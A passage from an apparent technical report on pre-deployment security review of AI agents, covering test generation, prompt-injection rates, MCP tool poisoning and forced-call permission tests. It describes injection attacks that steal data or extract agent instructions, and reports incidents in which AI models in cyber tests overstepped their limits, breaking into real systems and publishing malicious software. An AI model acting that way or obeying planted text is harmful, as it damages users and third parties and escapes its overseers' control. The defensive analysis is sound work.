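1. A language model reads the descriptions of the agent's tools and lists plausible workflows, with a point in each where something could go wrong.
2. It turns the workflows into realistic requests, varying the user's job and how much the user leaves to the agent. The main tests used 500 requests for each environment.
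3. A language model converts each test case in the benchmark into a safety rule. SafeAudit selects a small set of rules that together make the agent behave safely on the benchmark's cases, and a person removes duplicates. The email environment needed 12 rules.
4. SafeAudit adds the rules to the agent's instructions in turn and reruns the generated cases. Once a judging model rates a case as safe, SafeAudit drops it.

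The result is

uncovered rate = generated cases still unsafe after the last rule ÷ all generated cases

The workflows come from the list of tools rather than the agent's job, so they can include dormant permissions. For example, a staff member might ask the support agent to correct the phone number of a customer who shares a name with another customer. The agent could then call update_record for the first time and change the wrong record.

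The March 2026 results cover four environments from each of three benchmarks, and three small models that were already old.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 51.8–69.6% | 52.2–63.2% | 11.0–27.8% |
| AgentHarm | 12.8–18.6% | 6.4–10.4% | 12.2–19.6% |
| ToolSafety | 41.6–78.0% | 5.6–30.2% | 10.2–34.6% |

Llama's low rates on Agent-SafetyBench are surprising because it is the weakest of the three models. It may have done little harm because it often failed before reaching a step where it could, such as sending an email to the wrong person. With the rules in place, it completed 52% to 64% of ordinary tasks in these environments, compared with 80% to 88% for GPT-4o mini.

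Among five stronger models tested on Agent-SafetyBench, GPT-5 had the lowest uncovered rates, from 6.6% to 13.4% across five environments. Qwen3-32B had the highest, from 27.8% to 46.4%. The study has no results for models released later in 2026.

### What the uncovered rate measures

*Who Tests the Testers?* concludes that benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe patterns uncovered. This rate is a share of the cases that SafeAudit generated, and nobody knows how those cases relate to all possible failures. SafeAudit also instructs its generator to discard any pattern that a simple rule would block. A generator that follows this instruction well will produce a high uncovered rate even for a fairly thorough benchmark.

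On ToolSafety, the researchers classified only about 40% to 55% of the remaining unsafe cases as new kinds of failure. The others resembled something in the benchmark, so the agent had probably received a relevant rule and failed to apply it. The researchers attribute GPT-5's low rates partly to its greater ability to apply the rules to new cases.

The measured rate also depends on the judging model. When the researchers replaced their usual judge with GPT-4.1, the rate for GPT-4o mini in the email environment fell from 56.4% to 45.8%.

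Finally, SafeAudit's requests come from users with benign or ambiguous intentions, and it doesn't search for injections that hijack the agent. So GPT-5's low uncovered rates are not evidence that it resists prompt injection, and it usually failed to do so in the GrantBox tests.

### When a search stops finding anything new

No search can try every input, so testers have to decide when to stop. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that no widely accepted standard exists for how much testing an agent needs, and that developers rely on their own judgement. A natural stopping point is when further testing seems to reveal nothing more.

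*Who Tests the Testers?* includes a curve that seems to show this. The researchers measured GPT-4o mini's uncovered rate in two environments, using the first 10 generated cases, then the first 20, and so on up to 100. The rate rose and then levelled off. They interpret this as diminishing returns from a search whose coverage gradually broadens, though they say coverage can never be complete.

A flat curve is weak evidence of that, partly because the uncovered rate is a percentage, and percentages tend to stabilize as a sample grows. If 60% of the cases a generator produces are unsafe, the curve will level off near 60% whether the unsafe cases repeat one failure or contain a hundred different ones.

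Counting distinct kinds of failure would be more informative. A standard method, developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, estimates the chance that the next case will reveal a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases tested. If a tester runs 500 cases and finds 20 kinds that each occurred once, the chance is about 4% (20/500). If every kind has occurred several times, the chance is close to zero.

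Even that estimate applies only to more cases from the same generator, and a different generator may find much more. In Agent-SafetyBench's health environment, with GPT-4o mini as the agent and the same rules, the uncovered rate was 20.2% for a simple generator that asked a model directly for possible failures and 69.6% for SafeAudit. But in one ToolSafety environment with Llama 3.1 8B, SafeAudit's rate was 34.6%, while a method that starts from categories of risk reached 50.0%.

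The results of searches for injections also depend on the searcher. When Wang and colleagues replaced AgentVigil's starting collection with AgentDojo's handwritten attacks, its success rate stopped rising after about four rounds, while the full version kept finding more attacks on the same agent. OpenAI compared two attacking models on ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easier tasks but stalled on the harder ones, where GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. OpenAI adds that people may still discover kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

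The choice of searcher can also distort comparisons between models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, and warns readers to compare models with caution because Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models. A non-Claude model might score well partly because Shade's attacks are less effective against it.

Testers can reduce this problem by combining searches that work in different ways and using the results of one to guide another. SafeAudit currently generates its cases without checking which ones succeed, and its developers suggest adding this feedback. A tester could also give SafeAudit's list of harmful workflows to VeriGrey as goals. VeriGrey would then search for text that leads the agent to carry them out, which the list doesn't include.

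Telling the agent about known failures is a weak way to prevent new ones. In SafeAudit's experiments, many generated cases remained unsafe after the agent had received rules drawn from a whole benchmark. If a search finds a ticket that makes the support agent call assign_role, an instruction to ignore such tickets may not stop one that is worded differently, so removing the tool is the safer fix.

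## Where the approaches disagree

A developer can use all four approaches on the same agent, but time and money are limited, and people disagree about which approach deserves more of them. Much of the disagreement is about how low an attack success rate has to be, whether anyone can list an agent's needs in advance, and whether the reviewed system is the one that runs.

### How low is low enough?

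Attack success rates on leading models keep falling, which encourages people who favour training. But a company can't judge a rate without also knowing how many attacks arrive and how much damage each success could do. The number of hijacks to expect is

expected hijacks = documents read × share carrying an attack × attack success rate

Suppose a company's agent reads 100,000 documents a month, and one in a thousand carries an attack. Counting each reading of such a document as one attempt, the agent faces 100 attempts a month. The company should expect 0.5 hijacks a month, or six a year, at the lowest attack success rate in the Gray Swan competition (0.5%), and 8.5 a month, or about 100 a year, at the highest (8.5%). Finished attacks could succeed more often than either rate, because the competition also counted participants' drafts.

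The harm from six hijacks a year depends on which permissions the agent still has. Suppose an agent with a few tightly limited tools can at worst leave a misleading note, which costs $200 of staff time to fix. An agent that still has export_table can leak the customer database, which costs $2 million. With the weaker model and few permissions, the expected damage is at most $1,700 a month (8.5 hijacks × $200). With the stronger model and all 12 tools, it could be as high as $1 million a month (0.5 hijacks × $2 million). In this example, removing permissions limits the damage far more than a better model would.

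The argument is much weaker for an agent that pays bills, because the agent has to keep the tool that transfers money. Lowering the success rate of injection attacks may therefore be the main way to reduce the damage, along with limits on the amount and the recipient.

A company could also start from the number of hijacks it will accept. If it will accept one in ten years, and the agent faces 12,000 attacks in that time, the attack success rate has to be below about 0.008%. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 36,000 independent test attacks that all fail, from attackers as capable as the real ones.

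The average can also mislead, because hijacks may come in clusters. If the 100 attacks in a month are copies of one text, the agent may resist nearly all of them or obey nearly all of them. In the extreme case, a 0.5% rate means 100 hijacks in one month out of every 200 and none in the others. A company that could cope with one hijack every other month might not survive 100 in a single month.

### Attacks in the wild

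The share of documents that carry an attack is the least certain number in this calculation. The best measurement for the public web comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion pages collected in October 2025 for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. They found injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million.

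| Share of documents carrying an attack | Attacks a month | Hijacks a month at 0.5% | Hijacks a month at 8.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand (invented) | 100 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Eight in a million (web pages) | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.07 |

If the company's agent read random web pages, the lower success rate would mean about one hijack in 20 years. Most of these injections would also do little harm. Khodayari and colleagues added results from two other search services, for a total of 15,387 injections. More than half were meant to make a model produce junk, such as random numbers. About 4,100 were meant to stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, and 3,100 were meant to expose bots. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or hidden instructions, and 157 contained destructive or similar commands. But customer support agents were among the main targets of both these rarer kinds.

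The count is a minimum because a search for stock phrases misses injections that read like part of the user's task, and those tend to work best. In the same study, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, so attacks in the wild are often near-copies of one another, as in the clustered case.

In an experiment published in April 2026, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing these injections. Over 5,200 trials, smaller models followed the injection up to 8% of the time when they received plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

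Google reported a similar conclusion the same month from its own search of the web. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and a few crude attempts to steal data or delete files. Injections it classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace they would triple in a year, though from a low level. Neither search covered private email or support tickets, and Google's left out most social media.

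Other channels can be far more dangerous than the average web page. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports 157 confirmed malicious skills in a collection of 98,380, or 1.6 per thousand, about 200 times the density of injections on web pages. One actor accounted for 54.1% of the activity, so a single group can greatly change the share of attacks in a channel. Some of these attacks don't depend on fooling a model. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from OpenClaw's marketplace and found that 86.3% prompted the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite, much as ordinary malware does.

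Criminals are showing interest too. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements for injection tools on closed forums. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) relays a finding by the security company Zscaler that some sites hide text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. Both companies sell protection, and neither the advertisements nor the hidden text shows that an attack succeeded. OWASP's 2026 ranking acknowledged that recorded incidents remain few.

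A company can estimate what share of its incoming documents contain attacks by having people read a random sample. If 3,000 documents contain no attacks, the share is probably below one in a thousand, but one determined attacker could change that the next day. Incident reports would be better evidence if they included how many attacks the agents had encountered, how many had succeeded and which permissions the attackers had used. Without such reports, a company can be more confident about what a hijacked agent could do than about how often agents will be hijacked. This favours removing permissions first, wherever agents can do their work without them.

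### Can anyone list an agent's needs in advance?

The developer can write the support agent's list in an afternoon. If the list omits a tool, staff would notice when a ticket required it, and adding the tool would be a small change.

OpenClaw is at the other extreme. Imperva's *WP Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* describes it as a way to control a server remotely through many integrations, including WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. A list of everything its owner might want it to do over a year would rule out almost nothing.

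Granting permissions one task at a time helps when the user's request makes clear which tools the task needs, but not when the agent can find that out only from what it reads along the way. It also doesn't help when the attack requires the same tools as the user's task, as in 17% of AgentDojo's pairings of user tasks and attacks.

Logs from deployed agents would show how common each situation is. The large study by Oso and Cyera followed human workers, and researchers invented AgentDojo's tasks, so neither can show how real users' requests vary. A useful log would record the user's request, every tool call with its arguments, and whether the agent had already read untrusted text when the need for the call arose.

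The simplest measure is how often an agent uses a permission for the first time. If the support agent has handled 10,000 tickets with five tools, using each many times, it is unlikely to need another tool for similar work. Suppose instead that a personal assistant has completed 1,000 tasks using 60 permissions, 20 of them only once. The Good-Turing method, which estimates how often unseen kinds will appear, gives an estimate of about one new permission every 50 tasks (20/1,000). If the assistant handles ten tasks a day, its owner would have to approve a new permission about once a week, which seems bearable. If it needed a new permission every two tasks, the owner would probably approve everything or turn the limits off.

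Logs can overstate or understate the permissions an agent needs. They include permissions that the agent used without needing them, such as the stronger tools that some models choose after a network fault. They also omit needs that never had a chance to appear. If an assistant can't book flights, people soon stop asking it to, and the log then seems to show that nobody needs flights booked.

An experiment would avoid some of these problems. A company could withdraw rarely used permissions from half of its agents, chosen at random, and count the tasks that failed or needed extra approval over several months. If few did, there would be less reason to doubt that anyone can list an agent's needs. If many did, outside checks on each call would be the better choice for that kind of agent. The answer will probably differ between the support agent and OpenClaw, and some of the disagreement arises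 because people have different agents in mind.

### Tools that change after approval

Even an accurate list can become outdated, because MCP servers can later add tools or change ones that a developer has already reviewed.

A tool's description is part of the prompt, so whoever writes it can give the model instructions even if the agent never calls the tool. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 1, 2025) calls this attack tool poisoning and warns that a server can change a description after the user has approved the tool. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 7, 2025) showed how an untrusted server could steal a user's message history from an agent that was also connected to a trusted WhatsApp server. The untrusted server needed no access to WhatsApp because the agent already had it. Both reports demonstrated attacks on software from early 2025, and neither gave a success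 rate.

*ETDI* (2025) explains why such a change could go unnoticed. Standard MCP clients, the part of the harness that connects to servers, typically approved a tool once, often by its name, and did not recheck its full definition before each call. In the paper's example, a user approves a tool that supplies a daily wallpaper. The tool's maker later changes it to search the user's documents for financial terms and upload the matching files, but keeps the same name and version number, so the user is not asked to approve it again.

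Harmless changes are very common. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the published versions of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry as of August 2026. Just over half had changed what they advertised. In 40.6%, the change was silent, meaning the server's identifiers stayed the same while its description or destination changed. In 370 servers, or 4.2%, a remote address moved to a different host under the same registry name. A company that moves to a new hosting provider would produce the same record as an attacker who has taken over a server, so these figures measure the opportunity for attacks rather than the number of attacks.

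Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found slower change over 89 days in 2026. About 11.9% of server records changed within 30 days, but only 3.3% of descriptions did. Bharti counted all servers over a short period, whereas Kraishan counted only those with several versions over as much as a year. The descriptions in both studies are short summaries in the registry, which does not store the tool definitions that the model receives. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) examined the tools themselves and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1% by the latest versions.

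Pinning a tool's version doesn't fully solve the problem, because the remote service behind the tool can change while its name, version and description stay the same. *ProbeID* (2026) describes repeating identical test calls to tools on 16 servers and comparing the responses with earlier ones. From day 22 onward, seven tools gave different results, although every recorded server version was the same as at the start.

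In a case reported in The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), a developer had been using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool through an agent for about an hour when ordinary queries began to fail. Some returned text telling the agent to send back the user's login name, its own operating instructions and a list of the tools it was allowed to use. A review of the tool a day earlier would probably have found nothing wrong. Alibaba Cloud said the prompts were a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and that it would stop returning them. There is no evidence that any agent complied.

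### Approvals and model updates

Users can also widen an agent's permissions. Someone who chooses "always allow" for a calendar in March, a folder in May and outgoing email in July may have had a good reason each time. By July the agent can read private files and send them out, but nobody approved that combination. Twenty standing approvals make 190 pairs, and a user who sees one request at a time considers none of them. How quickly these approvals build up is an open question. Harness makers could answer it by counting the approvals still in force on each account.

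A model update does not change the agent's permissions but can change its behaviour, for better or worse, so the developer has to repeat the injection tests and attack searches.

### Anthropic's test environments

The documented permissions can also be wrong from the start. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. None involved prompt injection. The models had instructions to break into a simulated machine and find a hidden piece of information. According to their prompts, they had no internet access, but they did.

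Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the test environments. Neither company knew the connection was open. Four runs with Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company with the same name as the fictional target and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

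The earliest of these three incidents dated from April. Anthropic began reviewing the logs of 141,006 test runs on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed a similar breach, and identified all three incidents the next day. The review missed a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August, in transcripts the first search had overlooked. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests, or monitoring the logs during them, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

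The open connection explains how the models reached real systems, but only partly why they attacked them. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. It revised that view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), concluding that the models had acted recklessly and tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The test predates the Claude 5.2 models released in November.

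Accurate documentation would not have been enough either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

The models had orders to attack something and ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The mistake about permissions is much more ordinary, since a company could just as easily believe that its support agent's credentials are read-only when they are not.

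Outside enforcement handles some of these changes better than removal does. If a server adds a tool, a checker such as Progent will block calls to it until a rule allows them, whereas a developer who relies on removal has to notice the tool before removing it. But the checker can't block calls made over a connection that bypasses it, and it may still allow calls to an approved tool whose behavior has changed.

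Researchers could find out how often the running system differs from the reviewed one by selecting deployed agents a few months after their reviews and comparing what each agent can do with what its review recorded. They would have to test the permissions, for example by attempting a connection that should fail. Reading the configuration documents would not be enough, since Anthropic and Irregular both believed their environments were closed.

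## What a review before deployment can cover and claim

One attempt to reach an outside address would probably have shown Anthropic and Irregular that their test environments were open. A company can review its own agent the same way, by listing what the agent can do and then trying it.

### Permissions as the unit of coverage

If a developer reports that a support agent passed 200 tests, readers can't tell how much was left untested, because there is no total to compare 200 with. Granted permissions are a better unit of coverage than test cases because they form a finite list, which a reviewer can check for permissions nobody has addressed.

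For each permission, somebody records a decision to remove it, restrict it or test it, with the reason and some evidence that the decision took effect. Then

permission coverage = granted permissions with a recorded and checked decision ÷ all granted permissions

The developer can split each tool's range into the arguments that the job needs and all the others. The read_ticket tool can open 40,000 tickets, and a separate entry for each would be useless. The job needs only the ticket the agent is handling, and the other 39,999 can share one decision.

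A careless team could still reach 100% by marking everything "test" and running one easy test for each. Written reasons give some protection, because someone has to sign an explanation of why, for example, a ticket summariser should be able to appoint administrators.

### Listing permissions from live credentials

The list should come from the running system, because a design document records only what somebody intended. For the support agent, the developer could work through these steps:

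1. Connect to the MCP server with the agent's own credential and request the list of tools.
2. Look up what else that credential opens, such as the customer database itself.
3. Add any tools built into the harness, such as a command line.
4. Follow the agent's output to whatever displays or processes it. Browsers that load images in staff notes belong on the list, and so does any other agent that accepts requests from this one.
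5. Attempt some actions that the documents rule out, such as writing with a credential that is supposedly read-only.

The result can depend on who starts the agent. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes agents that act on behalf of a user from agents that an event or a schedule starts. When an agent acts for a user, that user's permissions must limit what it can do. If each new ticket starts a run automatically, the support agent uses its own credential. If employees can also start it and it uses their access, the list has to cover the access of the most privileged employee who might start it. In the ServiceNow attack, that person was an administrator.

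Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent without a managed identity and narrowly defined roles may reach sensitive data that nobody meant it to. A separate identity also makes the review easier, because the developer can look up one account instead of working out whose access the agent is using.

### Decisions for the support agent

Suppose the live list matches the 12 tools in the developer's original table, of which three are needed and exercised, two are needed but dormant, and seven are excess.

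| Permission | Decision | Restriction or reason |
|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | restrict | only the ticket that started the run |
| search_help_articles | test | needed in most runs, and the pages are public |
| write_internal_note | restrict | only on that ticket, and only plain text |
| send_email_to_customer | restrict and test | only to that ticket's author |
| escalate_ticket | restrict and test | only that ticket, once per run |
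| the other seven tools | remove | the job does not need them |

Removing the seven tools cuts the number of possible sequences of up to four calls from 22,620 to 780. The developer has to remove the tools' names from the prompt and also withdraw the rights from the agent's credential. If it is unclear whether the job needs fetch_url, the developer can withdraw it and rerun the tests, as Aletheia does.

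To exercise the two rare tools, the developer could write 20 tickets that report a stolen account and 20 that omit a necessary detail, then check that the agent escalates the first group and emails the people who sent the second. Rerunning the ordinary tickets would show whether the agent also escalates those unnecessarily. These tests remove both tools from the dormant set, but they are evidence only about honest tickets.

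### Reading tickets and emailing customers

Without the restrictions in the table, an attacker could still make the agent read another customer's ticket and email it out, using two of the five tools the agent needs.

Even with the restrictions, a less obvious leak remains. Suppose read_ticket returns the staff's internal notes along with the customer's text, and one note records a suspicion that the customer committed fraud. The agent is allowed to read this ticket and to email the customer. If a planted instruction leads it to send the customer everything it has read, the customer learns about the suspicion even though both calls stay within their limits.

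The person who submits a ticket may also be the victim of the attack. A customer might paste in a message from a scammer and ask whether it is genuine. Text in that message could lead the agent to reply, from the company's address, that the message is genuine.

The agent emails customers only to ask for missing details, so the developer can reduce both risks by having the email tool offer ten prepared questions instead of accepting free text. A hijacked agent could still choose the wrong question. That choice can carry about 3.3 bits of information (log₂ 10), where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question, so an email could reveal very little of a staff note. An employee would have to write the email when none of the ten questions fits.

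### The forced-call test

The developer can check these limits without fooling a model. In a forced-call test, a script takes the model's place and requests each granted call with hostile arguments. The harness and the systems behind it process these requests like any others, and the developer records what they allow. Developers already test harnesses using stand-ins for the model that give prepared replies. In this test, those replies contain the calls an attacker would want.

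A test of the support agent could run as follows:

1. The developer copies the system with its settings and access rules, fills the copy with invented customers and puts a distinctive marker in every private field.
2. The script makes one legitimate call with each tool, to confirm that the copy works.
3. It repeats the calls with arguments outside the permitted range, and also requests the tools that the developer has removed.
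4. It sends the same requests straight to the MCP server, to see which limits depend on the harness alone.
5. It chains calls together, passing the result of each to the next, and looks for the markers in a test mailbox and on an outside test server.

The results below are invented. They come from a first attempt, before the developer introduced the ten prepared questions.

| Forced call | Desired result | Actual result |
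|---|---|---|
| read_ticket with another customer's ticket | refused | refused |
| send_email_to_customer with a stranger's address | refused | refused |
| send_email_to_customer with all the text from read_ticket | no private markers arrive | markers from staff notes arrive |
| write_internal_note with an image address | no request to the outside server | request sent when a tester opens the note |
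| escalate_ticket 500 times in one run | refused after the first | all 500 accepted |
| export_table, after its removal | refused | refused by the harness, accepted by the server |

The last result means the developer deleted the tool's name from the harness but left administrator rights on the credential. Any other route to the server would make export_table available again. The 500 escalations would involve no theft, but they could make it hard for the specialists to find their real cases.

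Scripts can also try far more sequences than tests with a model. With one hostile argument for each of the five tools, all 780 sequences require 2,930 calls, or about 49 minutes at one call a second. With 12 tools, the 22,620 sequences would require 88,428 calls, or about a day. Trying several arguments per tool would multiply these times, so a tester would still have to choose the arguments most likely to reveal a problem.

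A forced-call test assumes that an attacker already controls the model, and official guidance supports that assumption. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C writes that an injection could, at worst, have the same impact as "giving an attacker direct access to those tools/APIs". The post does not describe a test, but a forced-call test gives a script the same direct access.

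The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA make a similar assumption about agents that misbehave without an attacker. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, and to test and attack the controls before deploying them. It recommends using AI systems as attackers only where stray actions could not harm critical systems. A scripted attack is easier to contain than an AI attacker because it makes only the calls its author wrote.

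Some professional testers also treat the model as hostile. In *AI Security Testing Services*, the security consultancy NCC Group advertises tests of resilience to attacks that it finds with "Models-As-Threat-Actors" methods.

### What forced calls can miss

A forced-call test covers only the arguments someone thinks to try. For example, a script that ran each of the GitHub assistant's approved commands in the usual way would have missed their lesser-known features.

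The test can also overstate the risk of some designs. CaMeL's planning model never reads untrusted text, so a script that replaces it has more power than an attacker who can only write a ticket. A more realistic test would replace the quarantined model, which does read the ticket, with a script that returns hostile values to the plan. For harnesses that ask a person to approve a call, the test can confirm that the request appears, but not that a tired employee would refuse it.

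The copy may also differ from the live system. The developer should make destructive calls only on the copy, but can repeat harmless ones on the live system. For example, the developer can request a dummy ticket that the credential should not be able to open.

### Possible harm and likelihood

The forced-call test shows what a hijacked agent could do. It doesn't estimate how often an attacker would succeed, because it doesn't involve a model. Injection tests estimate that rate for the attackers they include.

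The two results are more useful together. Suppose the developer has fixed the faults in the table, and the worst harm one attack can still cause is a misleading note that costs $200 to correct. If 100 attacks arrive each month, as in the earlier example, the damage is at most $20,000 a month, even if every attack succeeds. Suppose also that 12 of 300 injection attempts put a false statement in the note. At that 4% rate, the expected damage is $800 a month.

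The $20,000 figure depends on the restrictions, the cost of a note and the number of attacks. The $800 figure also assumes that the test attacks are as good as the real ones. If a better attacker succeeds ten times as often as the test attacks did, the damage rises to $8,000, which a company that had planned for $20,000 could absorb.

It therefore makes sense to run the forced calls first. They need few resources, and a given call usually gets the same result each time. The developer can then use the more resource-intensive model runs to test the permissions that remain. A search like VeriGrey could target the harmful calls that got through, while SafeAudit's method could look for mistakes the agent makes with the same tools when no one is attacking it.

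### What official and professional guidance asks for

The fullest official advice on deploying agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which Australia's cyber security centre wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced it on May 1. One of its invented scenarios closely resembles the support agent. A company lets an agent sort support tickets and look up accounts, and connects a third-party scheduling component without a thorough review. An attacker who takes over the component can reach account management, and then the agents that handle billing and refunds, because the agent still relies on authorisation decisions made when it started.

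A forced-call test can check whether withdrawing a permission takes effect while the agent is running. The script makes a permitted call, the developer withdraws the permission, and the script repeats the call without restarting the agent. If the second call works, the system is still using its earlier decision to allow the call.

The joint guidance recommends that companies keep a registry of agents tied to authorised roles, compare it periodically with the running agents, and keep a list of approved tools and versions. A company could do all this and still lack a record of every permission. For example, the registry could list the support agent under its proper role without showing that its credential gives access to 40,000 tickets.

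| Guidance | Permission inventory | Adversarial tests | Renewed review after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASD's ACSC and partners, May 2026 | in part: agents, roles and approved tools | yes, including regular penetration tests | in part: audits of privilege changes, regular checks of tools and continuous evaluation |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | in part: inventories of assets and risks | yes, before deployment | after an incident, before agents resume work |
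| David C for the UK's NCSC, December 2025 | no | no | no |

All three are advisory. ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out a support agent that reads about stolen accounts, however well its developer had reviewed it.

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote the October document mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they say some of it may apply to companies that deploy them. They exclude actions caused by prompt injection from their definition of a control incident, because the agent was following an adversary's instructions. A hijacked support agent would fall outside that definition, but limits on its access would help in the same way.

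The NCSC post is about design. Its most demanding suggestion is a rule that David C takes from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista and endorses. Under this rule, when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. After reading a ticket, the support agent could do only what the customer could do. This would block every excess tool, but also write_internal_note, which no customer may use and which the agent needs to serve its purpose. The developer would have to record that tool as an exception and make sure staff treat the contents of its notes as a stranger's claims.

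OWASP's list of risks for agents, which is separate from its list for language models, puts goal hijacking first, followed by tool misuse and the abuse of identity and privileges. OWASP (2025) says it designed the entries in response to incidents, and gives EchoLeak as an example of goal hijacking. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* recommends or draws from the list steps such as threat modelling before deployment, least privilege, input validation and human oversight. Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system and how. A team needs some inventory of what the agent can do, but can do the threat modelling entirely on paper. None of these steps is itself an adversarial test or a renewed review.

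NIST's work specifically on agents is at an earlier stage. In January 2026 its centre for AI standards, CAISI (2026), asked for information on measuring and improving agent security. According to MeriTalk, the questions covered testing, monitoring, least privilege and ways to undo an agent's actions. In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked how organisations should identify agents and adapt access standards to them. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them. The draft, open for comment until December 18, is meant to inform later practice guides.

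NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which adapts the institute's catalogue of security controls, is the project most likely to produce guidance a reviewer could follow. (Under a September 2026 executive order, US agencies now write "super intelligence" for AI.) As of October 20, the project listed single agents and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases but offered an outline only for predictive AI. For now, a company that wants to review an agent one permission at a time has to write its own procedure.

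### Claims a review can support

According to ASD's ACSC and its partners, gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". That is a fair warning against a general verdict such as "this agent is secure". A review can support narrower claims if each one identifies the system, the date and the test. For the support agent, these might be:

- On December 1, the agent's credential allowed five tools, and the server refused requests for the seven that the developer had removed.
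- During a run, the credential opened the current ticket and refused all 50 others that the script requested.
- The agent escalated 19 of 20 test tickets that reported a stolen account.
- In 300 attempts with a named attack tool, 12 put a false statement in the internal note.

Another reviewer could repeat each test and find the claim wrong, which is a good sign that the claim is meaningful. These results don't support a claim that nobody can hijack the agent, and they don't show that real attackers will succeed 4% of the time.

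The hardest claim to support is that the list of permissions is complete. A tester can show that a route to customer data exists by using it, but failing to find other routes doesn't prove that there are none. For example, a review of Copilot's tools alone would have missed EchoLeak. The report on the review should therefore name the routes that the reviewers checked and the ones they left out, so that readers don't assume an unmentioned route was checked and found safe.

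Even a thorough review leaves some risk, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. David C writes that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, the system may not be a good use for a language model. For the support agent, a misleading note is probably tolerable, but it might not be if staff closed accounts based only on those notes.

### Changes that should reopen the review

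Registry records and tools often change after a developer has approved them, so a review needs to state which changes would make it invalid. Some changes don't require repeating the whole review. If only the model changes, for example, the results of the forced calls still hold, because the model can't alter what the harness and server accept.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A server adds or changes a tool, or a credential gains a role | the permission list, the decisions and the forced calls |
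| The developer changes the model or its standing instructions | ordinary tests and injection tests |
| The harness changes | forced calls, ordinary tests and injection tests |
| The agent starts reading a new source, such as attachments | injection tests and the check for dangerous combinations |
| New software displays the agent's output, or another agent accepts its requests | the permission list and the forced calls |
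| A user gives a standing approval | the check for dangerous combinations |
| The live agent uses a permission for the first time | the decision on that permission, after reading the log |

Logs can also show when another review is needed. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. If the support agent suddenly requests tickets that its credential can't open, the restriction is working, but somebody should find out what the agent has been reading. After a serious incident, the company should check the agent's limits before it resumes work, as NIST, NSA and CISA advise.

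Developers are not notified of some changes. For example, an administrator can widen a role without knowing that an agent uses it. The developer can catch many of these changes by comparing the live tool list and roles with the approved ones every day. The 780 forced sequences take less than an hour to run and need no model, so a script can run them every night on a fresh copy of the system.
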